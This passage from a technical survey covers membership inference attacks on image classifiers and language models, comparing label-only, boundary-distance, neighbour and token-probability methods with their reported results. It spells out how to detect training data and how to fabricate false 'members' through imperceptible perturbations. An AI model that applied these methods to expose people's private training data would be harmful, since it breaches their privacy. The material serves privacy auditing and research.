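OSLO gives each example its own perturbation, so an easy photograph must keep its label under a larger change than a hard one to be classed as a member. On a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on 25,000 images, OSLO reached 96.2% precision while finding more than 1% of members. The best earlier label-only attack reached 71.4% under the same condition. Although OSLO needs fewer queries, the attacker also needed another 25,000 images from the same population to train the shadow models.

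### Ambiguous examples in safety classifiers

If training moves the boundary mainly around examples that would otherwise be close to it, an attacker should look for members among those examples. Hughes and colleagues did this with their safety classifiers. The training data for those classifiers can include conversations about self-harm or mental illness, so the mere fact that a conversation was in the data may be sensitive.

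Their method, boundary-targeted selection, first trains a separate classifier on data that neither the target nor the shadow model has used. For each label, it keeps the candidates whose correct label gets the lowest probability from this classifier. The attacker then scores these candidates with a simplified form of LiRA, which takes the logarithm of the target's confidence in the correct label and subtracts the logarithm of a single shadow model's confidence in that label. The attack needs the target's probabilities, so it is not label-only.

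An independent classifier finds these examples ambiguous or gets them wrong, so a target that is confident about one of them has probably memorized it. Across the four language models that Hughes and colleagues turned into classifiers, membership was easiest to detect in the tenth of examples with the lowest confidence and hardest in the tenth with the highest.

For conversations flagged as showing distress, their abstract reports that the attack recovered 19% of members at an FPR of 5%, 3.5 times as many as the standard attack. Their appendix makes the size of this improvement less clear, because it lists a TPR of 18.9% for LiRA without boundary-targeted selection on one of the classifiers that take several conversations by the same user as input.

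The improvement looks larger in a separate test on classifiers that screen social-media posts for depression. Boundary-targeted selection raised the AUC to 0.867 for both models tested, from 0.606 for one and 0.652 for the other. But the selected set had only 20 examples per label, so an FPR of 5% amounts to one or two non-members wrongly classified as members. The results also cover only the selected examples, so they are weak evidence of the risk to a typical member.

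Hughes and colleagues compared numerical representations of the texts and found no significant evidence that the ambiguous examples had unusual content, as measured by their distance from neighbouring texts. A developer therefore can't remove the most exposed conversations just by filtering out odd ones. Repeating training texts word for word made the ambiguous examples even easier to detect, while adding paraphrases instead made them harder.

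### Using neighbours in place of shadow models

Training hundreds of shadow models is impractical when the target is very expensive to train. In *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) study audits in which the developer has one trained model and can't train others. They query that model on neighbours of an example to estimate how it would score the example if it hadn't been trained on it. Some attacks on language models do the same with reworded texts. The rest of the calculation follows the offline version of LiRA, with the neighbours' scores replacing those of the shadow models.

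This attack identifies a member by its higher score relative to its neighbours, so it depends on the model's confidence falling as the input moves away from the member. If the neighbours are too close, the model's memorization of the member raises their scores almost as high as the member's. If they are too far away, their scores no longer indicate how difficult the example is. The more robust the model's confidence is around a member, the farther away the neighbours have to be.

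Rita and colleagues found no way to calculate the best distance in advance. For neighbours, one version of their attack uses similar test images from the same class. Another uses variations of the example, which the image generator Stable Diffusion makes by adding noise to it and then removing the noise. For one member image, variations made with a noise setting of 0.45 scored like a member, while those made with 0.75 scored more like a non-member. They also tried scoring the neighbours on an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before it had memorized individual examples. This lets the attack use closer neighbours, but outside attackers rarely have such a checkpoint.

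On CIFAR-10, a method using generated neighbours scored on an early checkpoint identified 85.0% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. An existing audit method that doesn't adjust for difficulty identified 23.4%, and LiRA identified 97.0%. These rates are far higher than for ordinary training images because the audit used 500 deliberately mislabelled images, which a model can learn only by memorizing. Rita and colleagues also selected the checkpoint and generator settings that gave the best results. A developer who planted the images can do the same because they know which ones the model trained on.

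### When the direction itself has to be learned

An attacker without shadow models or suitable neighbours may have to go back to comparing different examples. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) does this with the explanations that some services return alongside a label. One common explanation method, LIME, fits a linear model to the classifier's behaviour near the input. The attacker can then calculate the input's distance to that model's boundary with the formula for a linear classifier. A counterfactual explanation is an altered input that receives a different label, and the size of the change estimates the distance to the classifier's boundary.

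Hamdache and colleagues found that non-members sometimes lay farther from the boundary than members, so their attack uses a small calibration set of known members and non-members to learn both the distance threshold and which side of it indicates membership. With only two calibration examples from the Purchase records, it classified examples nearer the boundary as members and mislabelled many non-members. The threshold and direction stabilised at about 30 examples.

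With enough calibration data, the attack reached 95% accuracy on the Purchase records, using one query per example. On the Adult census records, where the classifier had no gap between training and test accuracy, it did no better than guessing. Hamdache and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the direction of the difference between members and non-members depended on the method that generated the counterfactuals. A reversed direction may therefore come from the explanation method rather than the classifier's boundary. Either way, an attacker who assumes members are farther away will label the wrong examples as members.

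Comparing members with non-members therefore gives no general rule, since which group lies farther from the decision boundary can depend on the data and on how the attacker measures distance. The claim about a single example, with and without training on it, has better support. It holds exactly for max-margin linear classifiers, and attacks based on it produce far fewer false positives on overfitted image classifiers. But training on an example may leave its distance unchanged even when the claim holds, and testing the claim requires estimating how the model would treat the example if it had not trained on it.

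In networks, the claim also depends on the perturbation. Li and colleagues repeated DHAttack on the three CIFAR-10 models, replacing the fade to white with other gradual changes. Fading to black worked about as well, with AUCs of 0.719 to 0.756, and blurring gave 0.597 to 0.653. Shrinking the picture gave 0.498 and 0.500 on two models, which is no better than guessing. On MobileNetV2 it gave 0.390, so members tended to look less robust than non-members there, even after the comparison with shadow models.

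## Classifiers trained on shifted or adversarially perturbed images

Developers often train image classifiers on altered copies of each picture. Data augmentation uses ordinary changes, such as small shifts, to improve accuracy on new pictures. Adversarial training uses changes chosen to fool the classifier. Both methods directly train the model to keep the correct label when a training picture changes. Whether the model is equally robust on unseen pictures depends on how well the training generalizes.

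### Training on shifted copies

Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained small CIFAR-10 classifiers on 2,500 pictures, using all the shifted copies of each picture in every epoch. With shifts of 5 pixels, test accuracy rose from 49.7% to 58.7%, and the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed. The score attack and the boundary-distance attack became less accurate, as expected against a model that overfits less. But the shift attack, which checks the model's labels on the same shifted copies, became more accurate. It was also more accurate than the score attack had been against the model trained without shifts.

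For 5-pixel shifts, the attack queries 21 pictures: the original and 20 copies. The model has trained on all 21 if the original is a member and on none of them otherwise. A model that labels an unseen picture correctly may still get some of its copies wrong. If it had a 95% chance of labeling each copy correctly, independently of the others, it would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. Real copies resemble one another, so the effect is weaker, but every extra copy gives the model another chance to make a mistake that it would not make on a member.

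The attack works best when its shifts are the same size as those used in training, so the attacker also has to guess that size. If the attacker shifts a member by some other amount, the model has not trained on that copy and is less likely to label it correctly. Choquette-Choo and colleagues don't regard this as a serious obstacle, since developers often use a standard shift for a given type and resolution of image.

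They also tested a more realistic training procedure, taken unchanged from FixMatch, which can train a ResNet to 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The procedure flips pictures at random, shifts them by up to 4 pixels, masks out patches and penalizes large weights. They attacked models trained on only part of CIFAR-10, some of which clearly overfit. An attack that queried 1,000 randomly altered copies of each picture matched or beat the score attack on the models trained with augmentation. The gap attack also improved on these models because augmentation had raised training accuracy more than test accuracy, so some of the leak came from ordinary overfitting.

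*How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?* (2020) derives the optimal membership attack on a model trained with augmentation. The attack uses the whole set of augmented copies of an image instead of a single image, which gives a theoretical reason for testing many copies.

Other experiments suggest that augmentation still protects privacy on balance. *Membership-Doctor* (2022) found across six datasets that querying augmented copies made attacks slightly stronger, but that models trained with augmentation leaked less than models trained without it. It left label-only attacks out of that comparison, reasoning that a copy's label carries the same information as the original's, but the shift attack works because the two labels sometimes differ. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that narrowing the gap between training and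 test performance consistently made attacks less successful, and that knowing the target's training procedure did not help the attacker.

The designs of these experiments may explain part of the disagreement. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained on every shifted copy to show the largest possible leak, whereas developers usually pick shifts at random. Augmentation probably reduces the risk in most cases, but a developer who audits a model with only unaltered images may underestimate the remaining risk.

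### How adversarial training works

An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly looks for the most damaging small change to each training picture and then adjusts the model to lower its loss on the changed picture. In symbols, training looks for the parameters that minimize

the average over training examples of: max loss(x + δ), over all changes δ of size at most ε.

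The perturbation budget ε usually limits the change to each pixel value. Finding the exact maximum of a network's loss within this budget is too hard, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes several small steps that raise the loss, and after each step it reduces any pixel change larger than ε to ε.

The maximum is easy to find for the linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5. With ε = 0.5, the worst change to a positive example lowers both features by 0.5, which lowers the score by 0.5 × (3 + 4) = 3.5. The score of the example (2, 1) falls from 5 to 1.5, so its predicted label stays the same. The score of (1.2, 0.6) falls from 1 to −2.5, and its loss rises from 0.31 to 2.58. Adversarial training therefore pushes the boundary strongly away from the second example, even though the classifier already labels it correctly when it is unaltered.

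In ordinary training, a large margin is at most a side effect. Adversarial training pursues it explicitly, but only around members.

### Adversarially trained models leak more

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, compared ordinary training with six methods of training robust classifiers. In one of their two main attacks, they took high confidence on the unaltered picture as a sign of membership. In the other, they perturbed the picture with PGD and measured the remaining confidence in the correct class. They chose the thresholds that worked best on the members and non-members under test, so a real attacker might do somewhat worse.

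The table compares ordinary training with PGD-based adversarial training. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the perturbation budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and Yale Face (photographs of 38 people) and 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST. The last column applies the gap attack's formula to the accuracies on perturbed images. It shows how well an attacker would do by checking only whether the model labels the perturbed image correctly.

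| Dataset and training | Test accuracy | Accuracy on perturbed pictures, members / non-members | Attack using confidence, unaltered pictures | Attack using confidence, perturbed pictures | Attack using only whether the label survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.0% | 0% / 0% | 57.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 87.3% | 96.1% / 46.6% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 74.7% |
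| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 92.2% | 4.4% / 4.1% | 57.1% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 90.9% | 96.9% / 68.1% | 58.3% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Yale Face, ordinary | 98.3% | 4.5% / 2.9% | 55.9% | 54.3% | 50.8% |
| Yale Face, adversarial | 96.7% | 99.0% / 77.6% | 61.7% | 68.8% | 60.7% |

For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, training images were about twice as likely as other images to keep their correct label under perturbation. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, whether an image keeps its correct label accounts for almost all of the attack's accuracy on perturbed images. For ordinary models, it reveals almost nothing about membership, because the perturbation is strong enough to change the label of nearly every image. A weaker perturbation might have separated members from non-members better for those models.

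To explain the leak, Song and colleagues point to the robust gap, the difference between accuracy on perturbed training images and accuracy on perturbed test images. The ordinary gap between training and test accuracy doesn't explain it. That gap was about 13 points for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, so the ordinary gap attack would have been right only 56.4% of the time.

They tested this explanation by varying the share of training images that were perturbed. As the share rose from half to all, the model's accuracy on unaltered test images stayed at about 87%, but the robust gap grew from 33 to 49 points and the attack's accuracy on perturbed images rose from 66.4% to 75.7%. Raising the perturbation budget from 2/255 to 8/255 similarly increased both the robust gap and the attack's accuracy.

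Song and colleagues also retrained the CIFAR-10 classifier six times, leaving out ten pictures each time, to compare models trained with and without the same picture. Leaving a picture out changed the model's confidence on it more under adversarial training than under ordinary training. The comparison covered only 60 pictures, but it supports the view that adversarial training increases the influence of individual examples.

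The result also held outside image recognition. Adversarial training raised the best attack's accuracy from 55.4% to 60.1% on smartphone sensor readings labelled with activities such as walking and sitting.

### When robustness does not add to the leak

Three of the six methods minimize a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of a PGD estimate of it. On Yale Face, one of these methods raised the accuracy of membership attacks to 76%, the highest figure for that dataset. But on Fashion-MNIST, attacks on models trained with the three methods were only 50.4% to 52.7% accurate, compared with 57.1% for the ordinary model. These models fit their training data poorly, with training accuracies of 75% to 90%, so there was little difference between members and non-members for an attack to detect.

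A model can also become more robust on unseen pictures while leaking less about its training set. Song and colleagues added a penalty to PGD-based training that brings the model's outputs on perturbed pictures closer to its outputs on unaltered ones. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy on perturbed test pictures rose from 68.1% to 78.7%, while the accuracy of the best membership inference attack fell from 64.5% to 51.5%. However, accuracy on unaltered test pictures fell from 90.9% to 87.0%. The gap between accuracy on perturbed training pictures and perturbed test pictures shrank from 29 points to 3, which fits the explanation that the leak comes from robustness confined to the training set.

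Some later work still describes the trade-off as general. For example, the survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says that leakage grows with robustness. Li, Li and colleagues (2022) reached a more limited conclusion in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*. They repeated the comparison using LiRA because earlier attacks had more trouble identifying the most heavily memorized members than the others. Adversarial training again increased leakage, but among adversarially trained models, the more robust ones did not necessarily leak more. Leakage was also less closely linked to the ordinary accuracy gap than in earlier studies.

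In the experiment with different perturbation budgets, more robust models leaked more, but a larger budget also widened the robust gap. The other results suggest that this gap matters more than robustness itself.

Adversarial training also changes how much robustness an attacker should expect from non-members. Under a perturbation of 8/255, no member kept its label on the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, but 46.6% of non-members kept theirs on the adversarially trained one. If an attacker used ordinary shadow models to set a threshold low enough to catch any members at all, that threshold would label at least 46.6% of the adversarially trained model's non-members as members. Taub, Grabovski and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *LeakBoost* that members' tendency to need stronger perturbations is sensitive to regularization and adversarial training.

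The attacker therefore needs to train the shadow models with the same method as the target, but needs only a rough idea of the target's perturbation budget. Against face classifiers trained with a budget of 8/255, the attack on perturbed pictures worked best with budgets of 9/255 or 10/255.

### Fabricated members

The person who submits an example for testing can alter it first. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*, show that changes too small to see can make a non-member look like a member. Their method follows the model's gradients to raise confidence in the correct class, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial attack. They call the altered images fabricated members.

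The table shows how well two attacks distinguished members from non-members before and after each pixel value was changed by at most 4/255. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10 with similar pictures from ImageNet.

| Dataset | Loss attack, AUC before / after | LiRA, AUC before / after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.632 / 0.055 | 0.719 / 0.648 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.896 / 0.386 | 0.958 / 0.660 |
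| SVHN | 0.555 / 0.038 | 0.606 / 0.410 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.731 / 0.068 | 0.847 / 0.500 |

On CIFAR-10, the loss attack ranked a fabricated member above a true one about 95% of the time. LiRA was harder to fool, possibly because the alteration also raises the shadow models' confidence, so comparing the target with them partly cancels the effect.

An attack's error rate on honestly submitted examples is therefore weak evidence of how reliable it is when the submitter wants a particular result. Gao and colleagues give the example of someone who alters their own private photographs and then accuses a company of training on them. A low loss would support the accusation even if the company had never had the photographs.

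Gao and colleagues tested only attacks based on confidence, but boundary distance may be just as easy to manipulate. In a linear classifier, moving an example directly away from the boundary increases its distance by the full length of the move. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so an invisible change of 4/255 to each value moves the picture a Euclidean distance of 0.87. A network's boundary curves, so a fabricator would not gain the full 0.87, but that is more than six times the median boundary distance of 0.13 that Chen and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 test pictures.

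### Detecting the alteration

Fabrication changes the input gradient, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the input. As the alteration raises confidence, the gradient shrinks. For logistic regression, the gradient's length is (1 − p)||w||, where p is the confidence in the correct class. In the linear example, raising both features of the point (1.2, 0.6) by 0.2 increases p from 0.73 to 0.92 and reduces the gradient's length from 1.34 to 0.42.

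In logistic regression, the size of the gradient can't be used to detect a fabricated member, because any unmodified example with the same confidence has the same gradient. In the networks that Gao and colleagues tested, fabricated members had smaller gradients than true members even at equal confidence. Between 98% and 99% confidence, for instance, the average gradient was 0.49 for fabricated members and 0.82 for true ones. These measurements are better evidence than their proof that a small fabrication step shrinks the gradient, because the proof assumes without showing that a curvature term is positive.

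Their proposed check flags an apparent member as fabricated if its gradient is unusually small. On CIFAR-10, it distinguished fabricated from true members with an AUC of 0.91. An auditor without access to the model's parameters can estimate the gradient from the model's confidence scores on slightly altered copies of the image, but the AUC with this method was lower, at about 0.82. The estimate used 100 random directions with two queries each, and it does not work if the model returns only labels.

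A fabricator who knows about the check can try to keep the gradient large. When Gao and colleagues added a strong penalty for small gradients to the fabrication method, the check's AUC fell to 0.59, but the altered pictures no longer lowered LiRA's AUC much (0.712, compared with 0.719 on unaltered pictures). This test covered only LiRA on CIFAR-10, where fabrication had a fairly small effect even without the penalty. Fabrication works much better against the loss attack, so a fabricator might be able to evade the check and still succeed against that attack.

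An auditor who uses this check to reject examples with very small input gradients may also reject some members, because members usually have smaller gradients than non-members. Rezaei and Liu's membership attack used gradient statistics to identify members.

Gao and colleagues tried to balance the two signals by giving less weight to an attack's score when the gradient is very small. Their test set was half members, a quarter ordinary non-members and a quarter fabricated members. On CIFAR-10, the weighting raised LiRA's AUC from 0.683 to 0.794. On CIFAR-100, it raised the AUC of RMIA, another attack that uses shadow models, from 0.801 to as much as 0.829. But at a false positive rate of 1%, RMIA found 26.4% of members without the weighting and at most 25.9% with it.

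An auditor who can get the original picture from an independent source doesn't need the check, because the fabricator then cannot alter it. Gao and colleagues call this the main practical limit of their attack. Their method also needs the model's gradients, although they suggest that a fabricator could estimate these through queries. They have not extended the attack to text or tables, where an unnoticeable change is harder to define.

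## Language models that reveal token probabilities

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability that depends on the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that occur in a text gives the probability of the whole text. The loss is the average of −ln(p) over those tokens, where p is each token's probability, so a probable text has a low loss. Unlike a classifier, the model doesn't sort its inputs into classes, so there is no decision boundary and an attacker can't measure a text's distance from one. An attacker also can't make arbitrarily small changes to a text, but can only replace, add or delete tokens.

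Training also affects altered copies differently in language models than in image classifiers. A slightly altered picture usually has the same correct label as the original, so a classifier that learns to label the original often labels the altered copy correctly. A language model learns to make the exact text more probable. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so raising one lowers others. If a training text contains "the minister resigned on Tuesday", training on it makes "Tuesday" more probable in that position and words such as "Monday" less probable.

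Altering a member should therefore reduce its probability more than altering a non-member does. Sensitivity to change is the sign of membership in attacks on language models, as it was in the Merlin attack, whereas the label-only attacks on classifiers relied on resistance to change.

### The neighbour attack

Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, turned this idea into an attack. It gives each text the score

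loss of the text − average loss of its neighbours,

and labels the text a member if the score is far enough below zero. *TRAP* (2026) describes the neighbours as a baseline for how probable the text should be. They adjust for example difficulty, as shadow models do, but the attacker doesn't need any data like the target's training data.

The neighbours come from BERT, a model that predicts a word from the words on both sides of it. Hiding the original word completely would lose its meaning. For "The movie was great", BERT might replace the last word with "bad". Mattern and colleagues therefore keep the word but obscure it, by randomly setting about 70% of the numbers that represent it to zero. They rate each substitute by

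BERT's probability for the substitute / (1 − BERT's probability for the original word).

If BERT gives the original word a probability of 0.6 and a substitute 0.1, the substitute's rating is 0.1 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.25. The division keeps a substitute from scoring poorly just because the original word fits well. The attack uses the 100 neighbours with the highest ratings, each with one word replaced.

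The table works through the score for two invented texts of 20 tokens, with four neighbours each.

| | Member with unusual wording | Non-member with simple wording |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the text | 3.10 | 2.40 |
| Losses of the neighbours | 3.52, 3.61, 3.45, 3.58 | 2.45, 2.38, 2.52, 2.41 |
| Average loss of the neighbours | 3.54 | 2.44 |
| Score | −0.44 | −0.04 |

A plain loss threshold would rank the non-member as the more likely member, but the neighbour attack ranks the two correctly. Over 20 tokens, the member's score of −0.44 means that the text is about 6,600 (e^8.8) times as probable as a typical neighbour. For the non-member, the factor is only 2.2. Part of the difference in probability between a text and its neighbour comes from the replaced word, and the rest comes from the words after it, which the model predicts from an altered beginning.

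Mattern and colleagues tested the attack on GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, after fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller collection). The news collection had 60,000 member article summaries and 60,000 non-members. The table shows the share of members that each attack found at an FPR of 1%. The reference attacks compare the text's probability under the target with its probability under a second model.

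| Attack | News | Tweets | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 3.50% | 2.08% | 1.06% |
| Reference: GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 4.24% | 5.66% | 1.21% |
| Neighbours | 8.29% | 7.35% | 2.32% |
| Ideal reference | 18.90% | 13.90% | 11.70% |

The ideal reference model was trained on other texts from the same collection, which a real attacker would rarely have. Attacks using reference models trained on similar news from elsewhere found at most 4.91% of members. The neighbour attack's advantage over these imperfect references is clearest at low false positive rates. On tweets, a reference model trained on posts about mental health gave a higher AUC than the neighbour attack, 0.81 compared with 0.77.

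If one candidate in ten is a member, an attack with a TPR of 8.29% at an FPR of 1% is correct for about 48% of the candidates it labels as members. At the strictest setting that Mattern and colleagues report for news, a TPR of 0.29% at an FPR of 0.01%, this share rises to 76%. Jebreel and colleagues asked for a share of 95% from attacks on classifiers.

### Are neighbours as likely as the original?

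Mattern and colleagues assume that a text and its neighbours are about equally likely in natural language, so that only overfitting can explain a much lower loss on the text. But a writer chose the original word to fit the sentence, and a substitute generated by BERT may fit less well. In "the New York Stock Exchange", almost any replacement for "York" is far less probable, whether or not the model was trained on the sentence.

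Texts differ in how much more probable they are than their neighbours, so the attacker can't correct for this gap just by lowering the threshold. A text full of names and fixed phrases loses more probability when perturbed than a loosely worded one, and the attacker can mistake this for membership.

An experiment in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tests the assumption fairly directly. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in members with similar ones, using the neighbour attack's method, and set a loss threshold that 10% of ordinary non-members passed. If the altered texts were as probable as natural ones, at least about 10% of them should have passed too. Only 2.5% of the altered arXiv papers and 2.3% of the altered Wikipedia articles did, so neighbours made this way are noticeably less probable than natural text.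 One-word neighbours are presumably closer to natural text in probability.

Small changes also seem to make better neighbours on GPT-2. Replacing two words instead of one lowered the TPR on news from 8.29% to 4.09%. Using only five neighbours also weakened the attack, which then found 2.98% of members, fewer than the plain loss threshold. Averaging over more neighbours presumably reduces the effect of any one badly chosen substitute.

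A text can have a lower loss than its neighbours without being in the training set. Mattern and colleagues note that the neighbour attack resembles DetectGPT, a method for recognizing machine-written text. DetectGPT relies on a model assigning higher probability to its own output than to altered copies of it, which the model can do even without training on that output. The neighbour attack might therefore misclassify an unseen text written in the model's style as a member.

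### Results on pretraining data

Fine-tuning on 60,000 summaries is very different from pretraining, the initial training on an enormous collection of text. Duan and colleagues attacked the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were pretrained on a public dataset called the Pile. They took members from the Pile's training portion and non-members from its test portion, so both groups came from the same sources and period.

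Across the whole Pile, the neighbour attack had an AUC of 0.499 on the smallest model and 0.511 on the largest. Plain loss reached 0.513 on the largest model, so subtracting the neighbours' loss gave no benefit. A reference attack reached 0.558 on the same model.

GitHub code was the only type of text on which any attack exceeded 0.6, with the neighbour attack scoring 0.660 and plain loss 0.678 on the largest model. Much of this may come from differences between member and non-member files. On one version of the GitHub test set, *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.79 for a "blind" attack, which does not use the model, and 0.81 for plain loss. But plain loss identified 37% of members at a low false positive rate and the blind attack identified none, so the model's loss did add some information.

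The attacks that Duan and colleagues tested were fairly weak because training hundreds of shadow models the size of Pythia was too expensive. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether a stronger attack would succeed. They trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text and attacked them with LiRA, using 128 shadow models per attack.

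When the models made one pass over an amount of text suited to their size, LiRA's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. More shadow models would hardly have helped, since doubling the number to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%. Pretraining therefore leaves a little evidence that weaker attacks miss. Hayes and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit for attacks that need less compute. That is reasonable for models like theirs, but they could not test much larger ones, and an attack that uses something other than the loss might do better.

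Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training data, only 713 were. For many texts, the result depended on chance features of training, such as the order of the data.

### Few passes and overlapping texts

The signal is weak partly because a model usually trains on each pretraining text only about once. Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model in two ways, using the same total amount of text. One pass over the full dataset gave an AUC of 0.620, and two passes over half of it gave 0.744. For a larger model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Duan and colleagues also found that attacks improved steadily with the number of passes.

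The amount of training data also affects attack performance. Duan and colleagues attacked copies of Pythia saved at different stages of pretraining. Performance generally rose quickly over the first few thousand steps, then declined as the model saw more text. Forgetting alone doesn't explain the decline, because the members tested always came from the last 100 steps before each copy was saved. A likely explanation is that the model overfits less as it sees more data. Models do forget, however, and Hayes and colleagues found that texts seen late in training were easier to detect than those seen early.

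Another reason is that non-members often contain passages that the model did train on, such as quotations, standard phrases and reused code. Duan and colleagues measured this with 7-grams, sequences of seven consecutive words. On average, more than 30% of the 7-grams in a Wikipedia non-member also appeared in the Pile's training portion. For GitHub, the average was 77%. Training makes those passages more probable wherever they appear, which reduces the difference between members and non-members.

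When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with an overlap of at most 20%, the neighbour attack's AUC on the largest model rose from 0.520 to 0.612 for Wikipedia and from 0.519 to 0.773 for arXiv papers. They caution that this is no longer an ordinary membership test, because the remaining non-members are unusual texts. A model might give such texts a higher loss even if shared passages had no effect.

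### Test sets split by date

WikiMIA, a widely used test set, separates members from non-members by date. Its members are Wikipedia text from before 2017, and its non-members are text from after 2023.

Duan and colleagues measured how much such a split inflates the results. They kept their Wikipedia members, which dated from before March 2020, and replaced the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onward. On the largest Pythia model, this change alone raised the neighbour attack's AUC from 0.520 to 0.626 and the reference attack's from 0.579 to 0.796.

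The newer articles shared only 13.9% of their 7-grams with the training data, probably in part because they covered new people and events. Recognizing new text may be useful in itself, but it doesn't help determine which of two old articles a model trained on.

### Min-K%++ and local maxima

Two well-known attacks use individual token probabilities instead of neighbouring texts. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Min-K%, which averages the log-probabilities of a text's least probable tokens, usually the lowest 20%. An unseen text is more likely to contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability. The attack's average AUC was 0.72, compared with about 0.67 for plain loss.

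Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, refined this attack using a more specific claim, that training texts tend to be local maxima of the model's probability. At a local maximum, any small change makes the text less probable. For continuous data such as images, second derivatives can identify a maximum, but words do not vary continuously. Min-K%++ therefore compares each token with the alternatives in the same position. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) gives the token's score as

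(ln p(token) − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln p over tokens drawn from the model's own predictions for that position. The attack then averages the lowest scores in the text, as Min-K% does.

For example, suppose the token in the text has a probability of 0.3 in two places. In the first, the model gives two other tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1. In the second, it gives 70 other tokens a probability of 0.01 each.

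| Alternatives to the token | μ | σ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 | −0.90 | 0.56 | −0.55 |
| Seventy, with probabilities of 0.01 | −3.58 | 1.56 | 1.53 |

Min-K% treats the two cases the same, but only in the second is the token a maximum. Checking for a maximum resembles a neighbour attack that tries every possible replacement for the token. It needs just one query, because the model already calculates the probabilities of all the alternatives. Unlike the neighbour attack, it ignores how a replacement would change the probabilities of the words that follow.

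Zhang, Sun and colleagues report that on WikiMIA, Min-K%++ had an AUC 6.2 to 10.5 points higher than the next best attack, averaged over five models. But WikiMIA splits its texts by date, so this result can't establish that local maxima reveal membership. Even if the words in training texts are local maxima, that may not help an attacker, since a well-chosen word in an unseen text may be one too.

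### A controlled test on OLMo 2

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a more carefully matched test. It uses OLMo 2, a family of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters whose training data is public at every stage. After pretraining, these models are trained on selected high-quality data (mid-training) and then taught to follow instructions (post-training).

Shi and colleagues removed non-members that shared 20% or more of their 13-token sequences with the training data. They then selected members with similar word frequencies and, where possible, similar dates and quality. A classifier given only the words could not separate the two groups, with AUCs of 0.48 to 0.52.

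The table shows each attack's AUC, averaged over four model sizes. Zlib divides the model's loss on a text by the text's length after ordinary file compression, so texts with a low loss for their compressed length look like members. ReCaLL measures how a text's probability changes when an unrelated non-member comes before it.

| Attack | Pretraining | Mid-training | Post-training | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
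| Plain loss | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Zlib | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Neighbours | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Min-K% | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| ReCaLL | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The neighbour attack and Min-K%++ both did worse than plain loss. Comparing a text with altered versions of itself should correct for difficulty, but here it seems to have removed evidence of membership or added noise. Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest attacks, did best of the 15 attacks that need no labelled examples.

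These AUCs may still be slightly too high. The filter removed non-members that shared many passages with the training data, but members could contain passages that also appear in other training texts. Matching word frequencies would not correct for that.

The high scores in mid-training came mainly from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The better attacks averaged an AUC of 0.88 on it, compared with about 0.61 on the question-and-answer pages from the same stage. Repetition does not fully explain such differences. Members from the general web data appeared nine times on average in training but were harder to detect than those from another set of mathematics problems, which appeared only 1.5 times. The average AUC over all these attacks rose from 0.56 to 0.60 as models grew from 1 to 13 billion parameters, but only to 0.61 at 32 billion.

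ReCaLL relies on the unrelated text disrupting the model's predictions more for members than for non-members. On GSM8K, its AUC was 0.10, so it ranked non-members above members about 90% of the time. Shi and colleagues explain that the problems follow a rigid format, so the unrelated problem serves as a worked example and makes members more probable. Reversing the rule would give an AUC of 0.90 there, but an attacker would need to know in advance which kinds of text require the reversal.

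Shi and colleagues also repeated the tests with randomly selected members that no longer matched the non-members. On one collection of mathematical web pages, the AUC rose by 0.29 for plain loss and fell by 0.31 for Zlib. The neighbour attack's AUC changed less, by at most 0.12. A badly matched test set can therefore hide evidence of membership as well as exaggerate it.

### AttenMIA: perturbing the text and reading the attention

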